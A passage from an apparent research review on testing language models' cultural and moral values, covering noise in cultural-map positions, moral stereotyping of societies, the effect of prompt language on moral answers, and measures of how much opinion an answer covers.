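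### How much of a map position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test by Tao and colleagues on twelve models. Most are small open models of 2023 and 2024, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the only one from 2026. They wrote 30 versions of the instruction, ten in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They also put one version to each model ten times with different random seeds. For each model m and question q they then computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

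NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers over the ten repeats, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means the noise in a model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases (42%). The next table gives each model's position under the neutral tone and the share of its questions with a ratio above 1.

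| Model | Developed in | Self-expression axis | Secular-rational axis | Questions above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 3.66 | 0.18 | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | US | 6.05 | −1.72 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 1.28 | 0.39 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 2B | US | 0.88 | 2.11 | 50% |
| Phi-3 Mini | US | 3.00 | −1.16 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | US | none | none | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 | 40% |
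| Qwen2.5 1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 20% |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 90% |
| AceGPT 7B | Saudi Arabia and China | none | none | 44% |

The figure for Claude is a lower limit, because its interface doesn't let users set a random seed and the researchers recorded no variation between repeats.

A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, though the standard deviation was only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Llama 3.1 has no position because it refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions. These gaps in the data are not random, since the two questions are among those on which societies differ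 most.

All ten models with a position are in the self-expression half of the map, and their average is 0.39 units from the position that Nguyen and Ahmad took from the earlier study. They conclude that the clustering near WEIRD societies replicates. But the individual models vary widely. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 3B are 4.2 units apart, slightly more than the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. The two smaller Qwen models are so high on the secular axis that they fall outside the paper's chart of countries. The lean toward self-expression values replicates across developers, but describing several of these models as near any Western country would be misleading.

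### The dispute over training data

If models lean West because of the text they were trained on, models trained on other text should lean elsewhere. Nguyen and Ahmad tested this with AceGPT, which its developers post-trained on Arabic text, and with the Qwen2.5 models, which were trained on a great deal of Chinese text. AceGPT refused to answer the question on national pride under every instruction, so it could not be placed on the map. As an illustration only, the researchers substituted the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, which put AceGPT at about (0.5, 1.5), near East Asian and Eastern European countries and far from any Arab one. The Qwen models stayed firmly on the self-expression side, with no consistent ordering by model size. The researchers therefore attribute the Western lean less to training data than to the instrument, which consists of ten questions asked in English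 and projected onto two axes.

The evidence against the training-data explanation is weak. A refusal does not show where AceGPT falls on the map, and its hypothetical position is less self-expressive than any other model's in the table. AceGPT's Arabic text also came in post-training, on top of whatever the model had learned before. The Qwen models had learned from English as well as Chinese, and they may draw more on the English text when asked in English. The two smaller Qwen models scored high on the secular axis, as East Asian societies do, but the largest did not. Tao and colleagues had named the English prompts and the developers' values as possible causes alongside the corpus, so these results do not contradict them. The results show that Chinese or Arabic training text does not by itself guarantee a Chinese or Arab position in an English test.

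The noise ratio is also limited because it measures a model's noise against the spread among models, while the claim about a Western lean concerns the distance between models and countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models rate the justifiability of divorce at 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between them. If one model's answers vary by 0.2 across seeds and by 0.5 across instructions, its ratio is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2, and it fails the test. Yet if a country's average is 3, the model is still about six points away, more than eight times the noise. A high ratio is therefore a good reason not to rank models against one another, but a model with a high ratio can still be usefully compared with some countries.

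The ten questions cannot be the whole explanation either. Atari and colleagues found the lean with 262 variables, Durmus and colleagues with more than 2,500 questions, and Wightman and colleagues with a different survey. None of their main measures depended on the map's two axes. Jeripity Venkata's study of personal advice found an individualist lean without giving the models a questionnaire. The language of the prompt is harder to rule out, because Durmus and Wightman also ran their default tests in English.

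The evidence therefore still supports the direction of the lean despite the criticism, at least for English prompts, and models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 show it too. It does not support exact coordinates, rankings of models or a single closest country unless the tester shows that these results hold under other wordings. Even the August paper, which used 30 instructions, left the question text unchanged, so it did not test the order of the options. A tester can reasonably report that recent models' answers are closer to Swedish than to Bulgarian opinion on a stated set of questions. The claim that GPT-4o has Finnish values rests on ten answers, six of which failed the noise test.

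## Testing what a model says other societies believe

A model needs accurate information about Nigerians to list their views on care homes, whatever its own default position. Even a model whose default matches the Nigerian majority can produce a bad list, for instance by omitting every minority view. Testers therefore have to measure a model's knowledge of a society separately from its default position. To measure that knowledge, they name the society in the prompt, ask the model how people there would answer a question, and compare its estimate with a survey of those people.

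*EvalMORAAL* tested what models say other societies believe, but the correlations it reported can't show whether a model's estimates are too high or too low, or whether the model makes societies look more alike than they are.

### Six moral values in 48 countries

Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari examined the direction of the errors in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They compared models' estimates with survey answers to the MFQ-2, the questionnaire on six moral values. Their preprint counted 93,198 respondents in 48 countries. The later figure is 90,802, which also appears in a conference abstract by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*

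*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate each of 36 statements from 1 to 5. They repeated every question ten times, which gave 17,280 answers for one model, and the study collected 103,680 in all. The researchers ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. They also weighted the human answers to match each country's population by age and sex.

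To measure how far a model was from a country overall, they used the Euclidean distance across the six values:

d = √( Σ (m_f − h_f)² )

Here m_f is the model's estimate for value f and h_f is the survey average. Suppose a model's estimate is 0.5 too high for care, 0.5 too low for purity and correct for the other four values. The distance is then 0.71, even though the errors average zero. The distance doesn't show whether each estimate was too high or too low, so a tester needs to report that as well.

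The models generally overestimated care and underestimated purity. They also overestimated the overall moral concern of some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated that of Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia, among others. Dolan adds that the models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries, particularly the less Westernized ones. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. According to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o estimated the overall moral concerns of Western nations more accurately than those of other countries.

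The researchers checked whether the English prompts or the choice of questionnaire had produced these results. Dolan reports that they surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The researchers then used data from 63 countries and 29 languages, based on Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that divides morality into seven strategies for cooperation, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. They found the same pattern. This second check is closer to the care home question because the theory treats family values as a separate domain.

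### How far to trust the errors

The result for overall moral concern is the easiest to question, because it depends on scalar invariance. If Nigerians agree with statements of any kind more readily than Australians do, they will score higher on all six values, and a model that doesn't reproduce this habit will seem to underestimate their moral concern. A tester can correct for this by subtracting each country's average across the six values from its score on each one, which leaves only the relative priorities. The contrast between care and purity should remain after this correction, because it concerns relative priorities.

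The choice of survey also matters more for some values than for others. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) derived scores for moral values from World Values Survey answers and compared them with MFQ-2 averages in 15 countries. The two sets ranked the countries similarly for purity, loyalty and authority, with correlations of at least 0.84. For the other values they correlated weakly or negatively, perhaps partly because the World Values Survey was not designed to measure those values. Still, the evidence that models underestimate purity is stronger than the evidence that they underestimate equality.

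Dolan quotes Atari as suggesting that models may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. This may be because people there publish more about what they think, so the training corpus contains better evidence. However, countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more people online, and the main survey was conducted online. In a country where few people use the internet, the respondents are probably less typical of the population, so some of the measured error may come from the survey rather than the model. The survey could also understate how far the model is from the whole population, for example if Nigerians who answer online surveys have more Western values than other Nigerians.

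The models in the study are also old. Zewail and Figueroa write in an Arabic newspaper article about the study, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يهتم بالحقوق الفردية في الغرب*, that they queried the GPT models in 2024. They say it is still unclear whether newer models, or models trained in languages other than English, show the same pattern.

### Flattened differences between societies

A model may also make every society look more like the average one. Suppose surveys give three countries average purity scores of 2, 3 and 4, and a model estimates 2.8, 3 and 3.2. The estimates correlate perfectly with the survey scores, but the gap between the first and last countries is 0.4 points instead of 2.

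Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for this flattening across 19 countries. He gave the MFQ-2 to two open models from each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, briefly told them which cultural background to adopt, and collected 50 sets of answers for each model and country. People's answers differed most between countries on authority, loyalty and purity. The small Llama model's answers differed much less, particularly on authority and loyalty. The small Mistral model's answers varied more, but they were too high or too low for every country. Münker concludes that the models homogenize moral diversity.

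His statistics support this conclusion only in part. He used analysis of variance, which tests whether a model's answers differ between countries by more than chance would explain. The small Mistral model's answers differed significantly on only 2 of the 36 statements, but the small Llama model's did on 21 and the small Qwen model's on 34, so some models clearly did distinguish between countries. A significant result doesn't show that the differences were as large as the human ones, because if a model gives almost the same answer every time, a shift of a tenth of a point can be statistically significant.

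The distances in the paper are harder to interpret. Münker describes them as mean absolute differences, which can't exceed 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the distance reported between the small Mistral model and Egypt is 4.79. The paper also says that the models represent Western cultures better, yet in its figures the average distance is larger for the five European countries (1.57) than for the five African ones (1.42). The distances are therefore poor evidence for or against the pattern that Zewail and her colleagues found. A more direct measure of flattening would divide the standard deviation of the model's national averages by that of the survey's. A model that fully preserved the differences between countries would score 1, and the score in the three-country example above is 0.2.

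*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared the variance of moral scores in the World Values Survey (WVS) with the variance in five models' scores. It was 0.075 in the survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models. The comparison is rough, because the survey scores came from ratings and the models' scores from log-probabilities. A second test avoids this problem by checking whether the topics on which a model's scores varied most were also the ones that divided countries most in the survey. On the WVS topics, every model's correlation was slightly negative and none was statistically significant. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and some dated back to GPT-2, so these results describe an earlier generation of models.

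### A wrong average and too narrow a spread

Flattening is an error in a model's estimates of national averages. An estimate can also have the right average but too narrow a spread, as can the model's own answers. In the invented example below, 100 people in one country rate their agreement that adult children must care for an ailing parent themselves, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two models estimate how many people chose each rating.

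| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Model B | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Model A overestimates support for the duty, while Model B gets the average right but misses the division in opinion. The total variation distance from the survey is 0.2 for Model A and 0.6 for Model B, so Model B describes the country's views less accurately despite its correct average.

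A list of views based on Model A's estimate would include those of firm supporters and firm opponents, though it might describe the opponents as a small minority. A list based on Model B's estimate would leave out both groups, who together make up 60 of the 100 people. Model B's error is therefore more serious for Overton pluralism.

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* used prompts about the average person, so it could not reveal this second error. Its ten repetitions show how much a model's estimate varies between draws, not how much disagreement the model predicts among Nigerians. To measure the predicted disagreement, a tester can ask the model how many of 100 adults in the country would choose each option, then compare the answer with the shares in the survey.

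In a Pew survey of 25 countries, 96% of Nigerians and 56% of South Koreans called homosexuality morally unacceptable (Christian Today, *In many countries, people see others as morally good*). "Most people there disapprove" is true of both countries, but it leaves out more than four in ten South Koreans. Average MFQ-2 scores can hide disagreement in the same way. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* found that the most common purity scores were near the bottom of the scale, so the average partly reflects a smaller number of people who care a great deal about purity. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Chinese participants' MFQ-2 answers were on average slightly more similar to Americans' answers than to other Chinese participants'. This can happen when one group's answers vary widely and the other's vary little, in which case the first group's average describes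 few of its members well.

More recent models also make errors that could make a society's views seem less varied than they are. Világgazdaság's *Harctérre küldenénk az AI-t* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the World Bank, who tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They compiled 450 situations in which someone breaks a social norm, then asked people and models how friends, acquaintances and strangers would react. All six models predicted disapproval, confrontation, gossip or avoidance more often than the human respondents did. The difference was especially clear where people expected bystanders to do nothing. If a model makes the same error when it describes a society's moral views, it may present a choice that people tolerate as one they condemn.

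### Whether people would do better

People misjudge foreign moralities too, so it may be unfair to hold a model to the standard of a survey. Atari, quoted by Dolan, similarly says that liberals and conservatives misread each other's values in predictable ways. Without a model, a company that wants to know what Moroccans think might ask an employee or hire a consultant, so the model only has to be more accurate than that person.

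The best human data for this comparison come from one country, the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) asked models and people to predict what Americans consider appropriate in everyday situations. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in Americans' ratings and GPT-5's for 91%, and the models were more accurate than the vast majority of individual people. Models probably do better on the United States than on other countries, because so much of their training data comes from there. The study also tested only predictions of the average judgment, so it doesn't show whether models can predict how much Americans disagree.

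Other studies compare groups within a society. *Adult Age, Moral Foundations, and Moral Stereotyping* randomly assigned participants to answer a moral questionnaire either as themselves or as they thought a typical member of an age group would. *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations* examines shared beliefs about the moral values of men and women. Neither shows how well people estimate the values of a foreign nation, which a comparison with the 48-country results would require.

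Researchers could collect such data by asking people in several countries to complete the MFQ-2 twice, once for themselves and once for the average person in another country. They would need to report both the typical individual's error and the error of the average guess. If a country's true score is 4 and two people guess 3 and 5, each is wrong by one point, but their average is correct. A model might therefore be more accurate than most individuals but less accurate than the average guess of a small group.

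A developer compiling a list of Moroccan views can ask Moroccans, so it matters little whether a model knows more about Morocco than the average American does. Zewail similarly told UMass Amherst that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. A widely used model can also give everyone who asks the same mistaken account of Morocco, while human consultants make different mistakes.

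## Testing whether the prompt language changes the moral answer

Few people who ask a model for moral advice name their country, but everyone writes in some language. If asking a question in Hausa produced answers that reflected Hausa speakers' views, developers could rely on the prompt language for much of the cultural adaptation. This would require answers to differ between languages and each answer to move toward the views of that language's speakers. Researchers can test the first condition with the model alone, but testing the second also requires data on the speakers' views.

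### Running the test

The tester writes a set of dilemmas, has them translated, and gives the model each version many times. The instructions and answer options should be in the same language as the story. The order of the options should vary, as in any questionnaire.

Suppose a model says in 70% of its replies that an adult child may place a parent in a care home, whether the question is in Dutch or in Mandarin. A tester who draws one reply in each language will see different verdicts with this probability:

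0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

The verdict seems to change 42% of the time even though the language has no effect. A *same-language repeat* helps testers avoid mistaking this variation for a language effect. The tester collects a second, independent set of Dutch replies and calculates how often the two Dutch sets disagree. Only disagreement between languages above that level is evidence of a language effect. With 100 replies per language, the share giving a particular verdict would have to differ by about 13 percentage points between languages before chance became an unlikely explanation.

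Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this noise but can make a tiny difference between languages look like a complete reversal. If "permissible" has a probability of 51% in Dutch and 49% in Mandarin, the model will answer "permissible" every time in Dutch and never in Mandarin.

To measure how much the answers depend on the translator's choice of words, the tester needs a second, independent translation into the same language. Repeating the same text doesn't show this. If the answers to two Mandarin versions of a story differ as much as the answers to the Mandarin and Dutch versions, the difference comes from the wording rather than from Mandarin.

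### The tests of 2024

In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test of moral reasoning, in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. For each of nine dilemmas, the model chose a resolution, then picked the four most important of 12 considerations and ranked them. The four ranked considerations get 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, and the main score is the total for those that appeal to principles such as justice or individual rights. Native speakers checked the machine translations into most of these languages and suggested changing only a word or two per dilemma.

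Scores were much lower in Hindi and Swahili than in the other languages, and ChatGPT's score in Hindi was no better than a random ranking's. Scores were high in English and Russian, but the verdicts often differed between the two languages. Language therefore affected the verdicts even where the models could evidently do the task.

*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2024), a companion study by the same researchers, is close to a test of steerability. The researchers stated an ethical policy in the prompt, such as putting loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality, and asked the models to resolve four dilemmas by it. The models followed the policy best in English, while in Hindi and Swahili they more often answered according to their own leanings. GPT-4 was the most consistent. The researchers acknowledge that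 the models may reason worse in those languages, but they favour an explanation based on values because the failures depended on the dilemma. That argument isn't decisive, since some dilemmas are also harder to understand than others.

The third test used the Moral Machine, a website where people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, generated 6,500 of these dilemmas with the website's code and gave them to models in the site's ten languages. The models' preferences changed with the language but did not match those of its speakers. Llama 3 70B preferred to spare fewer people over more, and pets over humans, in every group of languages. Gemini 1.0 Pro came closest to the human choices, but it didn't reproduce the differences between cultures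 in people's choices either.

All three studies ran the models at a temperature of zero, so they show little about how strongly a model favored its verdict in each language. They do show that other things can change along with the language.

### What else changes with the language

Translation can change the moral question. A language's ordinary term for a care home might suggest a clinic or a poorhouse, and the model would be judging a different act. *One Model, Many Morals* checked its translations by plotting each one as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the six versions of each sampled story formed a tight group. This check would reveal a badly garbled story, but "a small payment" and "a bribe" would presumably also lie close together, and a verdict can depend on which one the translator chose.

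A model's weaker ability in a language can look like a different moral view. In one of the same study's examples, a person has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model was asked to judge whether this is a reasonable explanation. Its answer was yes in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic its answer was no, on the ground that the trainer could no longer train effectively, so there was no point in continuing with her. That is a reason to accept the explanation, so the Arabic answer looks more like confusion than a stricter view of loyalty. In Hindi the model produced no usable answer. Testers can check for this problem by adding simple comprehension questions about each story and reading some of the model's explanations.

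**Refusals** also vary by language. Across the models that Vida and colleagues tested, 38% of Arabic sessions were invalid, compared with 1% of English ones. Gemini blocked many of the Arabic prompts as dangerous, and Llama 2 refused in every language. Uneven refusals can make moral ratings seem to depend on language when they don't. If one model rates an act 2 out of 5 in every language and another rates it 4, their average is 3. If the second model refuses in Arabic, the Arabic average falls to 2, although neither model gave a different rating. Testers should therefore report refusals by language and model, and compare two languages only on the questions that a model answered in both.

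Even when a model's answers are sound, treating a language as a culture can mislead. To compare models with people, Vida and colleagues assigned each language to whichever of the Moral Machine's three cultural clusters contained most of the countries where it is an official language. This put Arabic in the "Eastern" cluster with Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and left Spanish as the only "Southern" language. A mismatch between a model's answers and a cluster may therefore result from the grouping rather than the model. A user's language also doesn't reveal where the user lives, since someone who writes in Mandarin may live in Toronto.

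People's moral judgments can also depend on language. Khandelwal and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language, apparently because the foreign language stirred less emotion. A bilingual person or a multilingual model that answers differently in two languages is therefore not necessarily expressing the views of two cultures.

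### Judgments that diverge, explanations that converge

*One Model, Many Morals* is the broadest of these tests. It covers 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models have 2 to 70 billion parameters and come from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The human verdicts come from two datasets originally in English, one originally in Chinese, and *UniMoral*, which has verdicts from speakers of each language.

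On dilemmas originally written in English, the models' verdicts differed from their English verdicts 18% of the time in Spanish, 20% in Russian, and 21% in Chinese. The study compares these rates with one another, not with how often verdicts change when the same question is repeated in the same language, so an unknown share of the differences may be noise.

To see which language brought the models closest to people's verdicts, the researchers used weighted F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. English scored highest on every dataset from English, as one might expect. It also scored highest on *UniMoral*:

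| Prompt language | Agreement with its own speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models agreed with English speakers in English much more than with Hindi speakers in Hindi, which is the study's best evidence that changing the language doesn't bring a matching change of outlook. But in *UniMoral*, models choose between two actions. If each action is right about half the time, random guessing scores about 0.5 and always picking the same option scores 0.33. The Hindi result therefore suggests that many models could not do the task properly. In the Qwen family, scores in Arabic and Hindi also rose the most between 2 and 27 billion parameters, which again suggests that ability affected the results. Ability is a less convincing explanation for the gap between English and Spanish or Chinese, although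 each language had only 194 dilemmas.

On the Chinese dataset, where Chinese annotators supplied the verdicts, Russian prompts scored highest at 0.51, followed closely by English, Chinese and Spanish. English's lead over Chinese has attracted attention, but it is poor evidence that English prompts bring models closer to Chinese morality. The task was again to accept or reject an action, so if each answer was correct about half the time, even Russian prompts did hardly better than guessing. The ranking does show that Chinese prompts gave no advantage in matching the Chinese annotators' verdicts.

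The explanations varied less across languages than the verdicts did. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B score how much each explanation from Qwen3.5 27B, the best performer, drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on overall well-being, was the leading theory in every language but Hindi, with a share between 0.38 and 0.56. In Hindi the leading theory was deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, at 0.38. An expert checked 40 of the scores and found an average error of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi, so the scores behind the Hindi exception were less accurate.

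Some of this convergence comes from the test itself. One set of prompts cast the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and others told it to apply duties, justice or virtue. Each prompt gave the same instruction in all six languages, so the explanations were bound to share some theories. The finding would be stronger if it held for the prompts that named no theory. It also covers only one model, while the verdicts came from thirteen. Whether the prominence of utilitarian reasoning reflects a Western way of framing disagreement is a separate question.

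The study also tested whether the moral values of a language's speakers predicted the models' choices on the *UniMoral* dilemmas. Concern for care did not predict them in any of the six languages, and no value did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With so few dilemmas, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship, but it found no sign that the models adopt the speakers' priorities.

### The survey's own questions, in its own translations

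Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, avoided most of the translation problem by giving GPT-4o mini survey questions in the same translations that the human respondents had received. They used 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study about how justifiable particular acts are. They asked each question ten times per language, averaged the answers, and combined the averages into a score for each country, weighting each language by its share of use in that country's survey. For Nigeria, the weights are about 55% for English, 28% for Hausa, 14% for Yoruba and 3% for Igbo.

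The answers varied between languages, but they were closest to survey opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. WEIRD and other countries were generally nearer to each other in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each of these two groups stayed about the same or grew slightly. The pattern differed sharply between four kinds of question:

| Domain | Acts | What the model did |
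|---|---|---|
| Civic norms | Cheating on taxes, taking bribes, dodging fares, claiming benefits without entitlement | Condemned them almost equally in every language, and more than most populations do |
| Personal and bioethical | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries, and so was far from many others |
| Public and social order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | Differed from WEIRD populations in both directions, and was reportedly more permissive than others |
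| Political violence | Political violence | Varied more between countries than people do, and was generally more permissive |

Prompt language therefore made too little difference on some questions and too much on others. People in different countries disagree widely about divorce and abortion, but the model's answers on these topics barely changed with the language. People mostly agree in rejecting political violence, yet the model's answers about it varied considerably between languages. An average over all 13 questions would hide these opposite errors.

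The direction of some errors is unclear. Vicario and colleagues write that the model was more restrictive on personal and bioethical questions than people outside WEIRD countries. But they also write that its answers clustered with those of WEIRD countries and that those countries are more accepting, which would make the model more permissive. On public order, they report a consistent shift for non-WEIRD countries in one passage and no strong distortion along cultural lines in another. These conflicts don't affect the finding of reduced variation on personal questions, but they would have to be resolved before claiming that the model is stricter or laxer than, say, Egyptians.

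The political violence domain also consists of a single question, so its spread may reflect how that one phrase is worded in each language. The researchers suggest that the answers depend on how intense the violence seems.

Part of the mismatch with national opinion would occur with any model. In twelve of the countries and territories, including Argentina and Venezuela, all the interviews were in Spanish. The prompt contains no added information about the country, so all twelve get the same model scores. No model could reproduce the differences between Chile and Guatemala from the word "divorcio". A fairer test would check whether the model's Spanish answers fall within the full range of opinion in Spanish-speaking countries.

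### An effect that disappears when the story is explicit

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) tested one possible reason why a model's moral answers might differ between languages. People who live with corrupt officials and unreliable courts may write about bribes and tax evasion differently from people whose institutions work, and a model may learn that difference along with the language. Powdthavee preregistered both studies in the paper, recording the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

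Both covered Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3. They rated the acceptability of acts from 1 to 5. For each story, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each language and calculated the standard deviation of the nine averages. A larger standard deviation means the language made more difference.

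In the first study, some stories described institutional problems openly and others concerned private matters such as lying to a friend. The prompt language made no more difference to ratings of the institutional stories (0.19) than to ratings of the private ones (0.20). Language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variance across the 48,128 ratings.

The second study added ambiguous versions of the stories, which left open whether institutions worked. In the explicit version of one story, a police officer demands cash from a driver who has done nothing wrong, and the driver knows that contesting such charges is expensive and rarely works. In the ambiguous version, contesting sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Language made significantly more difference to the ambiguous stories than to the private ones (p = 0.007). Its effect did not differ significantly between the explicit and private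 stories (p = 0.142).

Powdthavee's explanation is that post-training teaches models a uniform response to open corruption, which suppresses what they learned from each language. A simpler explanation, which would also fit, is that the model has little to infer when a story gives the odds that a complaint will succeed. If the odds are missing, the model may infer them from whatever country it associates with the language.

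Both explanations assume the effect is real, but the evidence for it is thin. The main preregistered test, which compared the ambiguous stories directly with the explicit ones, was not significant (p = 0.086). Finding a significant result in one comparison but not in another does not show that the two differ. Across the 15 pairs of stories, the average standard deviation was 0.18 for the ambiguous versions and 0.15 for the explicit ones, a small gap on a five-point scale. The average for explicit stories in the first study was 0.19, so it changed more between the two studies than it differed from the ambiguous average in the second. The ambiguous stories also had only one translation per language, while the explicit ones had two, so the oddities of a single translation were less likely to average out in the ambiguous stories.

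Powdthavee also tested whether ratings differed more between languages whose countries had more different institutions, using indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. For the ambiguous stories, the correlation across all nine languages was weak and not significant (r = 0.16, p = 0.21), but it rose to 0.52 (p = 0.03) without Chinese. Chinese and Danish had the greatest institutional distance but nearly identical ratings. Powdthavee suggests that models answer in Mandarin from a largely Western baseline, and that DeepSeek applies special restrictions to Mandarin text about corruption and government. In the second study, DeepSeek did rate the institutional stories in Mandarin more strictly than four Western models, but there was no clear difference for the private stories.

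These explanations are plausible, but Powdthavee left out Chinese after seeing the data and describes that analysis as exploratory. Dropping each of the nine languages in turn would show whether Chinese is exceptional or whether the correlation depends on which languages are in the sample. Hindi doesn't fit the theory neatly either. It produced the most permissive ratings, even though Bengali speakers' institutions score lower on corruption.

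The ambiguous story in which a manager hires a less qualified relative had the lowest standard deviation of all 15 stories, at 0.04. The models rated it almost identically in Danish and Bengali, even though societies differ a good deal over what people owe their relatives.

### Variation and localization

*Variation* means that a model's answers differ between languages by more than noise. *Localization* means that they differ in the direction of the speakers' own views. A tester can measure localization by comparing the model's shift with the human one. If m is the average answer of the model and h that of the speakers, the localization of language L relative to English is:

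g = (m_L − m_English) / (h_L − h_English)

A value of 1 means that the model shifts exactly as far as people do, 0 means that it doesn't shift, and a negative value means that it shifts the wrong way. In this invented example, people and a model rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 to 10:

| Language | Speakers | Model | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.0 | 6.5 | – |
| Language A | 3.0 | 7.5 | −0.33 |
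| Language B | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0.25 |

The model passes a test of variation because its answer differs between the languages, but in Language A the answer moves away from the speakers' view, and in Language B it covers only a quarter of the distance. The measure is useless where the two groups of speakers hold nearly the same view, because the denominator is close to zero. It also ignores the starting point, so the tester should report how far the answer remains from the speakers' view.

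There is fairly good evidence that models' moral answers vary with the prompt language. The variation appears in dilemmas, survey questions and choices about self-driving cars, and in models from several developers, though its size is uncertain because noise and weak language ability account for some of it. The evidence for localization, meaning that answers shift toward the views of the language's speakers, is poor. Comparisons with human answers in the Moral Machine study, *UniMoral* and the values surveys found that models match speakers of some languages much better than others and don't reproduce the differences between them. Powdthavee compared ratings with indices of governance rather than with people's moral views, so even a strong correlation would have shown only that the variation has a pattern. None of these studies tested the largest models of 2026, which may handle Hindi or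 Swahili much better. Better command of a language would reduce the variation caused by misunderstanding, but it wouldn't necessarily bring a model's answers closer to the speakers' views.

A model may also have information about the local view but not use it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts that named a culture with prompts that relied on the language alone. In most of the models it investigated, naming the culture improved performance on its cultural questions by more than 10%. Those questions test cultural knowledge in general, not only moral views, but the gap suggests testing moral prompts both ways. If a model describes Moroccan opinion well when the prompt mentions Morocco but leaves it out when the prompt is only in Arabic, the model has the information but needs a cue to use it. The same study found a trade-off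 between accurate localization and variety in the output, so adding the country's name to every prompt could make the answers more local but cover fewer of the views people there hold.

Finding that a model's moral answers vary with the prompt language is not enough to show that the model adapts to culture. A brother in Rotterdam who writes in Dutch and a sister in Ankara who writes in Turkish may get different advice about the same parent, and both answers may differ from what the people around them think.

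## Measuring how much of a society's disagreement an answer covers

A tester can compare a verdict with a survey average, but a list of views needs a different measure. If a model gives the sister in Ankara four opinions on care homes, the breadth of its answer is the share of the opinions held around her that those four cover.

### Counting views and counting people

For one question and one answer, coverage relative to a human reference is:

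coverage = views in the reference that the answer represents / all views in the reference

Every view counts equally here, whether half the population holds it or one person in fifty. The prevalence-weighted form adds up people instead:

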